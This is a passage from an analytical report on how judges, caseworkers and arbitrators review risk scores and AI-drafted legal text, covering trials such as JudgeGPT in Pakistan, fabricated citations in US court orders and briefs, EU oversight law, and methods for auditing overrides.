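The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those in better health, whatever their scores, rather than by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from having to piece together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on recent changes. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also point out that the tool predicts how much danger a child is in, while the team has to decide whether an investigation would help, and that a family the agency already knows well may gain little from another investigation.

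Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool were more accurate and fairer than the tool would have been alone. They had to estimate this because the law did not allow them to test automatic decisions. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large when teams had the tool, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4 percent of the children were Black.

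A second trial found benefits when officials' decisions moved closer to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score for some cases. When they had the score, they ordered more foster care and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. Reports are a weaker measure than injuries, because moving a child to foster care may change who is in a position to report.

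Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions help reconcile the two trials. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they departed from a score, they often argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. A score can therefore decide some extreme cases and leave the rest to human judgment.

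### Conditions for a useful override

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has important facts that the tool lacks. Child-welfare workers had the allegation itself, while the Colorado tool relied on past records. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city worked mostly from a page of facts that the tool had already counted. They also had a few facts that it had not counted, but most judges used those poorly. Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell facts that matter, such as a drug problem that needs treatment, from facts that mean little, such as an out-of-state address.

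Overrides can also help when the tool has a fault, predicts the wrong event or uses the wrong threshold. But such errors recur across cases, so the agency should fix the tool instead of relying on reviewers to catch them.

The more and less skilled judges overrode the tool equally often, so the number of overrides doesn't indicate their quality. Judging individual reviewers by results takes many cases. Each judge in the mid-Atlantic city heard about 600 cases and released about 500 defendants, so each judge's misconduct rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That makes it hard to distinguish a judge whose overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 points from one who matches the tool. A court can therefore discover that overrides are making its decisions worse long before it can tell which judges are responsible.

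## Judges and lawyers checking text written by AI

A risk score is a single number that a judge can set aside if they disagree with it. A draft ruling from a language model, by contrast, may reach the right result but cite a case that does not exist, or read well but omit the fact that should have decided the dispute. The judge can find such errors only by comparing the draft with its sources, and some comparisons take much longer than others.

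| To find out whether | The reviewer has to |
|---|---|
| a cited case exists | search a legal database |
| a quotation is accurate | find the passage in the case |
| the case supports the point | read the relevant part of the case |
| the draft left out something important | read the parties' filings and evidence |

Suppose a draft cites 30 cases. Looking them up might take half an hour. Reading enough of each to see whether it supports the draft takes five hours, at ten minutes a case. A judge who writes her own ruling does this reading as she goes, so a full check can take nearly as long as writing the ruling.

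Some errors survive even careful review. If a draft makes *n* statements, each is wrong with probability *q*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance that at least one error remains is

$$1-\bigl[1-q(1-c)\bigr]^{n}$$

If a ruling contains 40 statements, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, about 8 percent of rulings still contain a mistake, compared with 33 percent without review. These figures assume that errors are independent and exclude omissions.

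Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that reviewers have difficulty noticing a model's mistakes because its text is fluent and statistically typical. A chat window makes this worse by showing one polished answer, with no sign of how much a second attempt would differ. They also suspect that judges will use models mostly in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail.

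The reviewer may also have little reason to look for errors. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024), cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, decided the outcome first and then asked a model to justify it. A judge who already agrees with the conclusion can easily overlook a bad argument for it. She has made the decision herself, but by not writing the justification, she loses a chance to discover that her reasons are unsound.

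In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen and other researchers gave law students different kinds of AI help as they worked on legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students needed 30 percent less time, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference. Highlighting also leaves the whole document in front of the reader, who can still notice what the software missed.

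### How judges use AI for text

Few federal judges in the United States say they use AI to write rulings. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the survey of judges mentioned at the start of this report. In December 2025, 110 judges answered a question about what they used AI for. Thirty percent named legal research and 15.5 percent named reviewing documents. Only two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, and three to edit them. Five said they used it to inform decisions and two to make them.

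These answers probably understate the use of AI in judges' chambers, the offices where law clerks do much of the research and drafting. About 40 percent of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some said they did not know whether anyone did. One judge's clerk asked an AI tool for a legal memo out of curiosity, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. A third of judges permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

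Judges' reports of their own AI use are not fully reliable. Fifteen judges reported using at least one AI tool for their work, three of them weekly, and then said they did not use AI in their work. Reported use also depends on who is surveyed. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every judge in a National Center for State Courts study used generative AI, but that study had sought out early adopters. These judges found it most useful for tasks such as planning events and drafting speeches.

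Federal judges use AI legal research tools more than general chatbots. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 38.4 percent had used Westlaw's AI research features and 28.6 percent had used ChatGPT. A tool that searches real cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still misstate what a case decided. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues found false or unsupported statements in 17 to 33 percent of answers from leading legal research tools. The tools have changed since then, but a reviewer who only checks that each case exists would still miss false statements about what it decided.

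### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people and a large backlog of cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an AI assistant called JudgeGPT for its trial courts and tested it with 1,559 judges from 118 courts. The assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now old. For each question, it retrieves ten passages from about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites them in footnotes. The judge can open these footnotes to easily check that a source exists and what it says.

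The trial randomly assigned judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures, with practical assignments, on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted training | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
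| Additional logins per judge | 56 | 10 | no access |
| Additional prompts per judge | 212 | 25 | no access |

Targeted training also led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. Edits are easier to check because a judge can compare the new paragraph with the one she wrote, whereas checking the answer to an open question requires her to do the research herself.

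Some judges still delegated the core of their work. In about a fifth of all prompts, they asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little input from them.

The best-known result of the trial is that courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimated this figure by comparing districts in which different shares of judges had received JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024. They did not compare the three groups on this measure, because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district rather than by judge. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges had received the tool and training, which corresponded to 1,848 additional resolved cases a year, against an average of about 29,200.

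This evidence is weaker than the random assignment of judges might suggest. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 979 judges signed up for the first wave; 487 received access immediately and 492 were to receive it later. But the measure of exposure is the share of a district's sitting judges who were trained, so it also depends on how many volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Differences in earlier years were small, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

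The effect also looks too large for how little judges used the tool. If a fifth of the judges in an average district produced the 6.3 percent increase by themselves, each resolved about 32 percent more cases. For a typical judge in the trial, who decided 115 cases a month, that would be about 36 more. Trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, or 22 a month, which seem too few to produce 36 additional decisions. The tool may well have helped judges work faster, but probably by less than the estimate implies. An evaluation by researchers who had not built the tool would be more persuasive.

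### What appeals and writing scores can show

To check whether decisions got worse as courts resolved more cases, Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district with median exposure, the rate fell by less than 1 percent, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large increase unlikely.

An appeal shows that the losing party objected, not that the ruling was wrong. People appeal if they can afford to and think they can win, and litigants can't complain that a ruling rests on a misreading of a case if they never discover it. The appeal rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a court used to resolve 1,000 cases with 19 appeals, and now also resolves 63 simple ones that nobody appeals. The rate falls to about 17.9 per 1,000, although no ruling has improved.

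Reversals on appeal would be better evidence, because a second court would have found an error. Appeals in Pakistan are slow, so it may take several years before enough have been decided to draw conclusions.

Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began, without labels showing which was which. It preferred the later opinion about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42 percent for judges without access. The difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

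These scores measure how good an opinion looks to a reader, which is the quality a language model is best at improving. A reader who has only the opinion cannot tell whether it omits the defendant's best argument. The judges also chose which opinions to submit. In addition, a model may favour text that another model helped to write, as some experiments described earlier found.

More than half of the judges in the comparison group, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they often used generative AI, and a detection tool classified 15 percent of the text in their opinions as written by AI. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT partly with other AI tools. Lawyers could test correctness more rigorously by checking a random sample of rulings from each group against the full case files, without knowing which judges had JudgeGPT.

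### Court orders with AI errors

In July 2025, two US federal judges, including Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors in them. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case, against an unwritten chambers policy. On June 30, the court published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. A defence lawyer pointed out mistakes on July 22, and Neals withdrew the opinion and has since put the policy in writing.

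The other judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) similarly explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake.

Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers reported the problems within two days. They were well placed to do so because they knew who was suing their client.

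Both judges said the drafts had not gone through review, so the original rulings provide little evidence about whether review works. Wingate's corrected order is more informative. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that it still cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. A database search would have shown that the case did not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate's letter three months later did not mention it.

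The letter did describe new safeguards. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before it reaches Wingate, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case. Printing the cases should expose invented ones, but someone still has to read them to check whether they support the ruling.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and moved the case to another judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including misreadings of Supreme Court precedent as well as the fabrications. Robinson notes that the court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Two of the three appeal judges signed the criticism, and the third joined only the final paragraph, which gave the result.

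In February 2026, in a case about Texas election law, the same appeals court had commented on another judge's use of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI...* quotes the remark. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI to help with parts of an election case, though Jones was not certain it was this one. She quoted a senator's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, and added that the public must not think judges outsource theirs.

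In *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, Zeller identifies the trial judge as Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the survey of federal judges, and argues that the newspaper article did not support the implied accusation. Jones did not identify any mistake caused by AI. The remark may discourage other judges from discussing their use of AI, which would make such mistakes harder to trace.

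### Lawyers and fabricated citations

Courts have caught many more lawyers than judges using invented citations. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide by November 2025, many involving people without a lawyer. The database can include only fabrications that somebody noticed, so it does not show how often they occur.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit identified 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misrepresentations in a single reply brief, the Texas Lawbook reports. The brief defended a lawyer whom a trial court had ordered to pay $33,000 for not investigating a claim before suing. The appeals court found that AI had written most or all of the brief and fined the lawyer who signed it $2,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). In its opinion, the court relied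 on its existing powers to discipline lawyers.

Other courts have imposed heavier penalties. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In New York, a judge ended a case because of false citations, and the lawyer responsible had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

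Whether such penalties deter anyone depends on how often courts detect the problem. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,500 worth of time by not checking a brief. If one bad brief in ten leads to a $2,500 fine, the expected fine per bad brief is only $250. Damage to the lawyer's reputation may be a stronger deterrent, but a careless lawyer can still benefit most of the time.

Catching mistakes in text written by AI often depends on the opposing side, which has a strong interest in finding them. This safeguard fails if both sides rely on AI without checking its output. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which a judge removed the lawyers on both sides over their use of AI.

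An invented case can also pass from a lawyer's draft into a court's ruling. In many US courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order for the judge to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a divorce ruling that the trial judge had signed. The ruling relied on fictitious cases and appeared to have been drafted by the husband's lawyer. Judges approved other people's drafts long before language models existed, and courts worried about AI drafts have reason to examine this practice too.

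### Experiments with legal work and planted errors

Randomized studies show why lawyers accept the risk of using AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had law students complete four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

In a later trial of newer tools, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues assigned law students to use OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI that retrieves real sources, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity. On the tasks where o1-preview helped, it raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent. But students with o1-preview submitted some invented material, while those with Vincent AI submitted about as little as those without AI. Retrieving real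 sources therefore seems to reduce the reviewer's work. The participants were students working on exercises, and experienced lawyers might catch more errors, or might check less under a full caseload.

These trials measure the quality of the finished work, which depends on both the tool and the person checking it. To isolate the checking, researchers can plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. One group received correct advice from a language model, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, the errors still influenced them: the group with flawed advice scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning,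 compared with 85 percent for the other group.

Researchers could test judges the same way, by giving them draft rulings that contain an invented case, a real case that does not support the point, or a missing fact. Some drafts should have no errors, to show how often judges make correct text worse. The results would probably differ by type of error, because an invented case is easy to catch by looking it up, while a missing fact leaves nothing in the draft to look up. A court could use the results to decide where its judges should spend their limited time.

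### AI arbitrators with human approval

With the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, the parties can correct the software's summaries before it drafts an award, and the human arbitrator can change the draft before issuing it.

Letting the parties check the summaries is a sensible way to find omissions, which are the errors that take an outside reviewer the most work to catch. A builder who claims payment for extra work will notice at once if the summary leaves out the email approving it. The parties are less useful for checking the reasoning, since each will object mainly to the parts that hurt its case. The human arbitrator therefore has to decide which objections are right and whether the proposed award follows from the evidence.

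The arbitrator may approve the draft too easily. The draft proposes a result and a sum of money, which can anchor the arbitrator's own estimate, as the irrelevant $75,000 figure did for federal magistrate judges. If the arbitrator's fee is fixed, a quick approval also pays better per hour than a careful review.

Mistakes that the human arbitrator misses will usually be final. US courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident partiality, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the contract or the evidence. An appeals court could correct Wingate's injunction, but a party that loses in arbitration rarely gets a second decision on the merits. The human arbitrator's review therefore matters more than a trial judge's review of a similar draft.

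No awards had been issued by March 2026, so it was not yet possible to calculate how often arbitrators change the drafts before approving them. That rate would be easy to collect but hard to interpret, because an arbitrator can rewrite half the sentences and leave a wrong result in place, or change a single number and prevent a serious injustice. The association could learn more by having a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases without the draft. If the draft strongly influences arbitrators, those who had it should make awards closer to the software's proposed figures than those who did not.

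## Rules and procedures for human review

European law and American court rulings generally require a person to make the final decision when software advises a court or agency. They give much less guidance on how that person should check the software, and they do not require evidence that the check improves decisions.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The rule covers bodies such as benefits offices, and a separate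 EU directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result unread, since the decision would no longer be "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score but only outlined its method, citing trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

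The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Under a narrower reading of Article 22, companies could avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. The applicant would then have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made and the bank would not know how the score worked.

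Similar reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow its software. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU's ruling depended on a factual finding about what lenders do, and the court set no percentage. High agreement also doesn't prove that staff rely on the software. If courts used the agreement rate as the test, an agency could comply by rejecting a few recommendations at random, which would only add errors.

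### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the quality of review. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include helping judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case.

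Courts do not have to comply with these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Taylor Wessing notes include law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and those sections contain both oversight duties. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which was written when the amendment was still a proposal.

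Once the duties start, being aware of automation bias may not protect people from it. The doctors in Pakistan followed errors planted in a language model's output, despite their training in AI.

### Loomis and the limits on risk scores

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so defendants have challenged risk tools under the constitutional right to due process. In the Loomis case, prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

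Loomis argued that he could not check COMPAS's accuracy because its formula was secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have considered gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report containing the score must also warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses.

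These limits are hard to enforce. If the other reasons would have led to the same sentence, the score added nothing; otherwise, it decided the matter. A high score can also lead a judge to give the other reasons more weight. In *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report published by Urban Milwaukee, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said that whatever the instructions, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

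### Green's criticism of oversight duties

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that these policies rely on reviewers to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people are bad at. As a result, the policies give agencies false confidence in faulty tools and shift the blame for failures to the reviewer.

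Dane County's short bail hearings show how this could happen. If the tool makes a serious mistake, its maker can say that the judge had the final word, and the judge can say that the county told her to use the tool and gave her no time to check it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green also criticises the warnings required by the Loomis ruling. A general warning that a score may be inaccurate does not help a judge tell which scores are wrong.

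Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

One reply to Green's proposal is that some reviewers do have the necessary skill. Colorado's child-welfare teams apparently did better with a risk tool than the tool would have done alone, and about one bail judge in ten improved on a good tool. The proposal can allow for these cases, because an agency with evidence of that skill could present it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to produce the evidence, and there is a good case for requiring it from the agency that wants the tool.

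Other researchers accept that people monitor algorithms badly and propose changing the task. Noti and Chen suggest giving the monitoring to software, which would decide when a person needs advice. Nielsen and colleagues would show several of a model's responses side by side, with the overlaps highlighted, instead of the chat window's single answer.

However, approving a tool in advance cannot replace reviewing individual cases. A carefully tested tool will still give the wrong score to a man whose file contains someone else's conviction, and he needs a person with the power to correct it.

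### Reasons for human judgment other than accuracy

People may reasonably want a human to decide even if software would make slightly fewer errors. A hearing lets the person affected answer the case against them before someone who can still change the result, which shows them respect even when the result stays the same. An official who approves recommendations without reading them provides no hearing, so this argument supports a human decision only if the official listens to the person affected.

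Accountability also requires a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning behind it. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a judge who has a model write her opinion is really deciding the case, since lawyers have traditionally seen justifying a decision as part of judging. But accountability can distort decisions. Elected bail judges were more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election, which suggests that requiring reasons and allowing appeals is a safer way to hold judges accountable than electing them.

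Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules would allow, for a reason such as youth, illness or remorse. A tool that predicts reoffending cannot represent such a reason. But mercy can also hide partiality, as in the Virginia courts where judges more readily overlooked high risk scores for white defendants. A court that values mercy should therefore check whether similar defendants of different races receive mercy equally often.

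None of these reasons shows how much accuracy a court should give up. Lawmakers might accept an error rate of 21 percent instead of 20 if people got a real hearing, but they would find the increase much harder to defend if the reviewer only signed a form without reading it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a judge records her own decision before she sees the machine's advice, the advice cannot anchor her first view of the case. The court also learns what she would have decided alone, so it can measure the advice's influence in each case.

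Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people predicted pretrial misconduct most accurately when they made their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. In 36 percent of cases their first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, but seeing the algorithm's estimate made about a third of those predictions worse.

Their own experiment included a group that followed the same procedure. They measured the influence of the advice as

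$$I = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{machine's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a person first estimates 20 percent, sees the algorithm's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 30 percent, the algorithm's influence is 0.25. The average influence in this group was 0.32. People who stay close to their first estimates keep the good ones but also reject good advice, and the group predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone.

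First estimates may also become less independent over time. The algorithm in the experiment never predicted a risk of zero. People who received no advice predicted zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. People who always received advice almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing the advice. A court that uses this procedure should therefore withhold the machine's output entirely in some cases, to check whether its judges are learning to anticipate it.

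### Predictions without recommendations, and written reasons

A court can give the judge a probability without a recommendation. She then has to decide how much risk justifies detention, and can't deflect blame by citing a recommendation. Adding a recommendation in Kentucky changed bail decisions even though the scores stayed the same, so removing one could change them too. But the Kentucky evidence does not show that judges decide better without a recommendation, and letting each judge choose a threshold is likely to increase noise. If lawmakers want the same threshold everywhere, a recommendation is a sensible way to communicate it.

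Some agencies require reviewers to give written reasons for an override. Naming a specific fact may stop a reviewer from acting on a vague impression, and the written reasons give the agency something to audit. A good form would also have the reviewer state whether the tool had already counted that fact, which could expose double counting. Green points out that researchers had not tested whether written reasons improve overrides.

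An agency could also ask reviewers for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree with the machine, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice. The Loomis ruling goes further by requiring Wisconsin judges to give independent reasons for a sentence even when it fits the score.

### Advice or review only in selected cases

In their experiment, Noti and Chen also tested advice that appeared only when a second model predicted it would help. They had trained that model on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, and it correctly predicted whether the algorithm or the person would be more accurate in 74 percent of cases.

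Selecting when to show the advice raised participants' scores to 0.781 out of 1, from 0.755 when it appeared at random times. They scored 0.825 when the advice appeared only if it was more accurate than their first estimate. Better selection could therefore help considerably more, although a real system would not have the outcome in advance.

Poor selection could do real harm, since people follow rare advice more closely even when it is wrong.

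A court could use its own cases to learn when advice helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how a trial that randomly provides or withholds advice can identify the kinds of cases in which advice reduces errors. The rule for when to provide it has to be fairly simple, because if a court checks hundreds of narrow categories, advice will seem to help in some of them by chance.

Selecting only some cases for human review is a bigger step, because software then decides the rest. In the EU, an agency would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to let software make decisions with serious effects, and would have to let people obtain human intervention.

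### Feedback and wider discretion

Feedback could show a judge which of her overrides work, but it has to include what happened to the defendants. Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment learned only what the algorithm had predicted. With practice, their first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, but the participants became only slightly better at predicting what defendants did.

Feedback on released defendants alone could make judges too strict, because they would hear about failed releases but never about unnecessary detentions. Individual stories carry a similar risk, since some judges in the mid-Atlantic city released fewer people after one of their earlier defendants was arrested for a violent crime. A court could instead report rates, such as the share of the 60 people a judge released against advice who came back to court, next to her colleagues' rate. Training might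 help judges use such figures, since it changed how Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT.

A court could also give more discretion to reviewers whose overrides have proved accurate. Nielsen and colleagues favour a system in which judges rely on a tool if it predicts better than they do, and judges who predict better than the tool know this and can use their own judgment. No court seems to have tested this, and it is difficult to identify the better judges.

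Suppose 10 of 100 judges are better than the tool. A test passes 8 of them but also wrongly passes 9 of the other 90, or 10 percent. More than half of the 17 judges who pass are then no better than the tool. If the court repeats the test on new cases and requires judges to pass both times, about 6 of the better judges and 1 of the others will remain. Two rounds of testing could take years, and a judge's skill may change when the tool changes.

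### Software that flags unusual decisions

Software can also check a judge's decisions. The judge decides first, and the software privately alerts her if, for example, she is about to jail someone with a very low risk score. Most decisions would produce no alert, so she would have more time to consider the ones that did. Noti and Chen's experiment is the closest test of this idea, because their software responded to the participant's first estimate.

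Which decisions the software flags as unusual depends on what it compares them with. If it compares a decision with what the court's judges usually do, it will flag a rare act of mercy and miss a bias that most of the judges share. If it compares the decision with predicted risk, it can expose a shared bias but will also flag lawful decisions based on something other than risk. In either case, the alert should prompt the judge to reconsider her decision but not oblige her to change it. If judges deferred to nearly every alert, the software would in practice be deciding those cases, which would again raise the concern behind the SCHUFA judgment.

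### An audit of 400 overrides

A hypothetical court wants to know whether its stricter judges were right to override a risk tool 400 times. In 250 cases, the judges released a defendant the tool recommended detaining. Of these defendants, 190 came to court and 60 did not. In the other 150, the judges detained a defendant the tool recommended releasing, so nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

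Let *x* be the number of the 150 detained people who would have missed court. The share of overrides that were right is then

$$\frac{190+x}{400}$$

The share of correct decisions could be anything from 48 to 85 percent. Suppose the court counts a missed hearing as one unit of harm and a wrongful detention as four. The 250 releases avoided 190 wrongful detentions, or 760 units of harm, and led to 60 missed hearings, or 60 units, for a net benefit of 700. If *x* of the 150 people detained would have missed their hearings, the net benefit of the detentions is *x* − 4(150 − *x*), or 5*x* − 600.

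| Detained people who would have missed court | Overrides that were right | Net benefit of the detentions | Net benefit of all overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | −600 | 100 |
| 30 | 55% | −450 | 250 |
| 120 | 78% | 0 | 700 |
| 150 | 85% | 150 | 850 |

The court can already conclude that the overrides as a whole did more good than harm by its own standard, even in the worst case. It is less clear whether the detentions did, because they meet that standard only if at least 120 of the 150 people were likely absentees. A single figure for all 400 overrides would not show this uncertainty.

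The successful releases also do not prove that the judges chose well. Perhaps 76 percent of everyone the tool recommended detaining would have come to court. In that case, judges who released 250 of them at random would have done equally well, and the court should change the tool's threshold.

If the court assumes that the 150 detained people would have behaved like released people with the same scores, its estimate of *x* will ignore any private information the judges had. For example, if 20 percent of those released people missed court, the court would estimate *x* as 30.

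Random assignment of cases gives the court a better answer. Suppose 2,000 defendants whom the tool recommended releasing were assigned at random, 1,000 to stricter judges and 1,000 to more lenient ones. The 150 detained people were among those assigned to the stricter judges.

| | Stricter judges | More lenient judges |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants the tool recommended releasing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detained | 150 | 50 |
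| Released | 850 | 950 |
| Released and missed court | 102 | 124 |

If the lenient judges had released everyone, between 124 and 174 people would have missed court, depending on how the 50 detained people behaved. Because of the random assignment, the figure for the stricter judges' defendants should be about the same. Of those, 102 were among the people they released, so

$$124-102 \;\le\; x \;\le\; 174-102$$

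and *x* is between 22 and 72. Chance could move either limit by about 30 people, but even then *x* would be well below 120. The court can conclude that these detentions did more harm than good and should restrict them, while leaving judges free to release people against the tool's advice. If it regarded the two errors as equally bad, the detentions would need *x* to be at least 75, and the data would be too close to settle the question.

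This reasoning assumes that defendants would have behaved the same way whichever judge released them. It could fail if the lenient judges also ordered more supervision, so the court should also compare the conditions of release.

Random assignment of advice answers a different question, whether showing judges the recommendation improves their decisions. Let *m* be the number of people whom judges release and who miss court, *g* the number whom they release and who return, and *ℓ* the cost of a wrongful detention relative to a missed hearing. Following Ben-Michael and colleagues, for two equally large groups,

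$$\text{change in harm} = (m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}) - \ell\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the stricter judges had advice for their 1,000 defendants, so that *m* is 102 and *g* is 748. In another 1,000 similar cases, chosen at random, the same judges decide without the recommendation. They release 800 people, of whom 95 miss court and 705 return. With advice, then, 7 more people miss court and 43 more return. If *ℓ* is 4, the change in harm is 7 − 4 × 43 = −165. Leaving chance aside, the advice helped, mainly by preventing 43 wrongful detentions.

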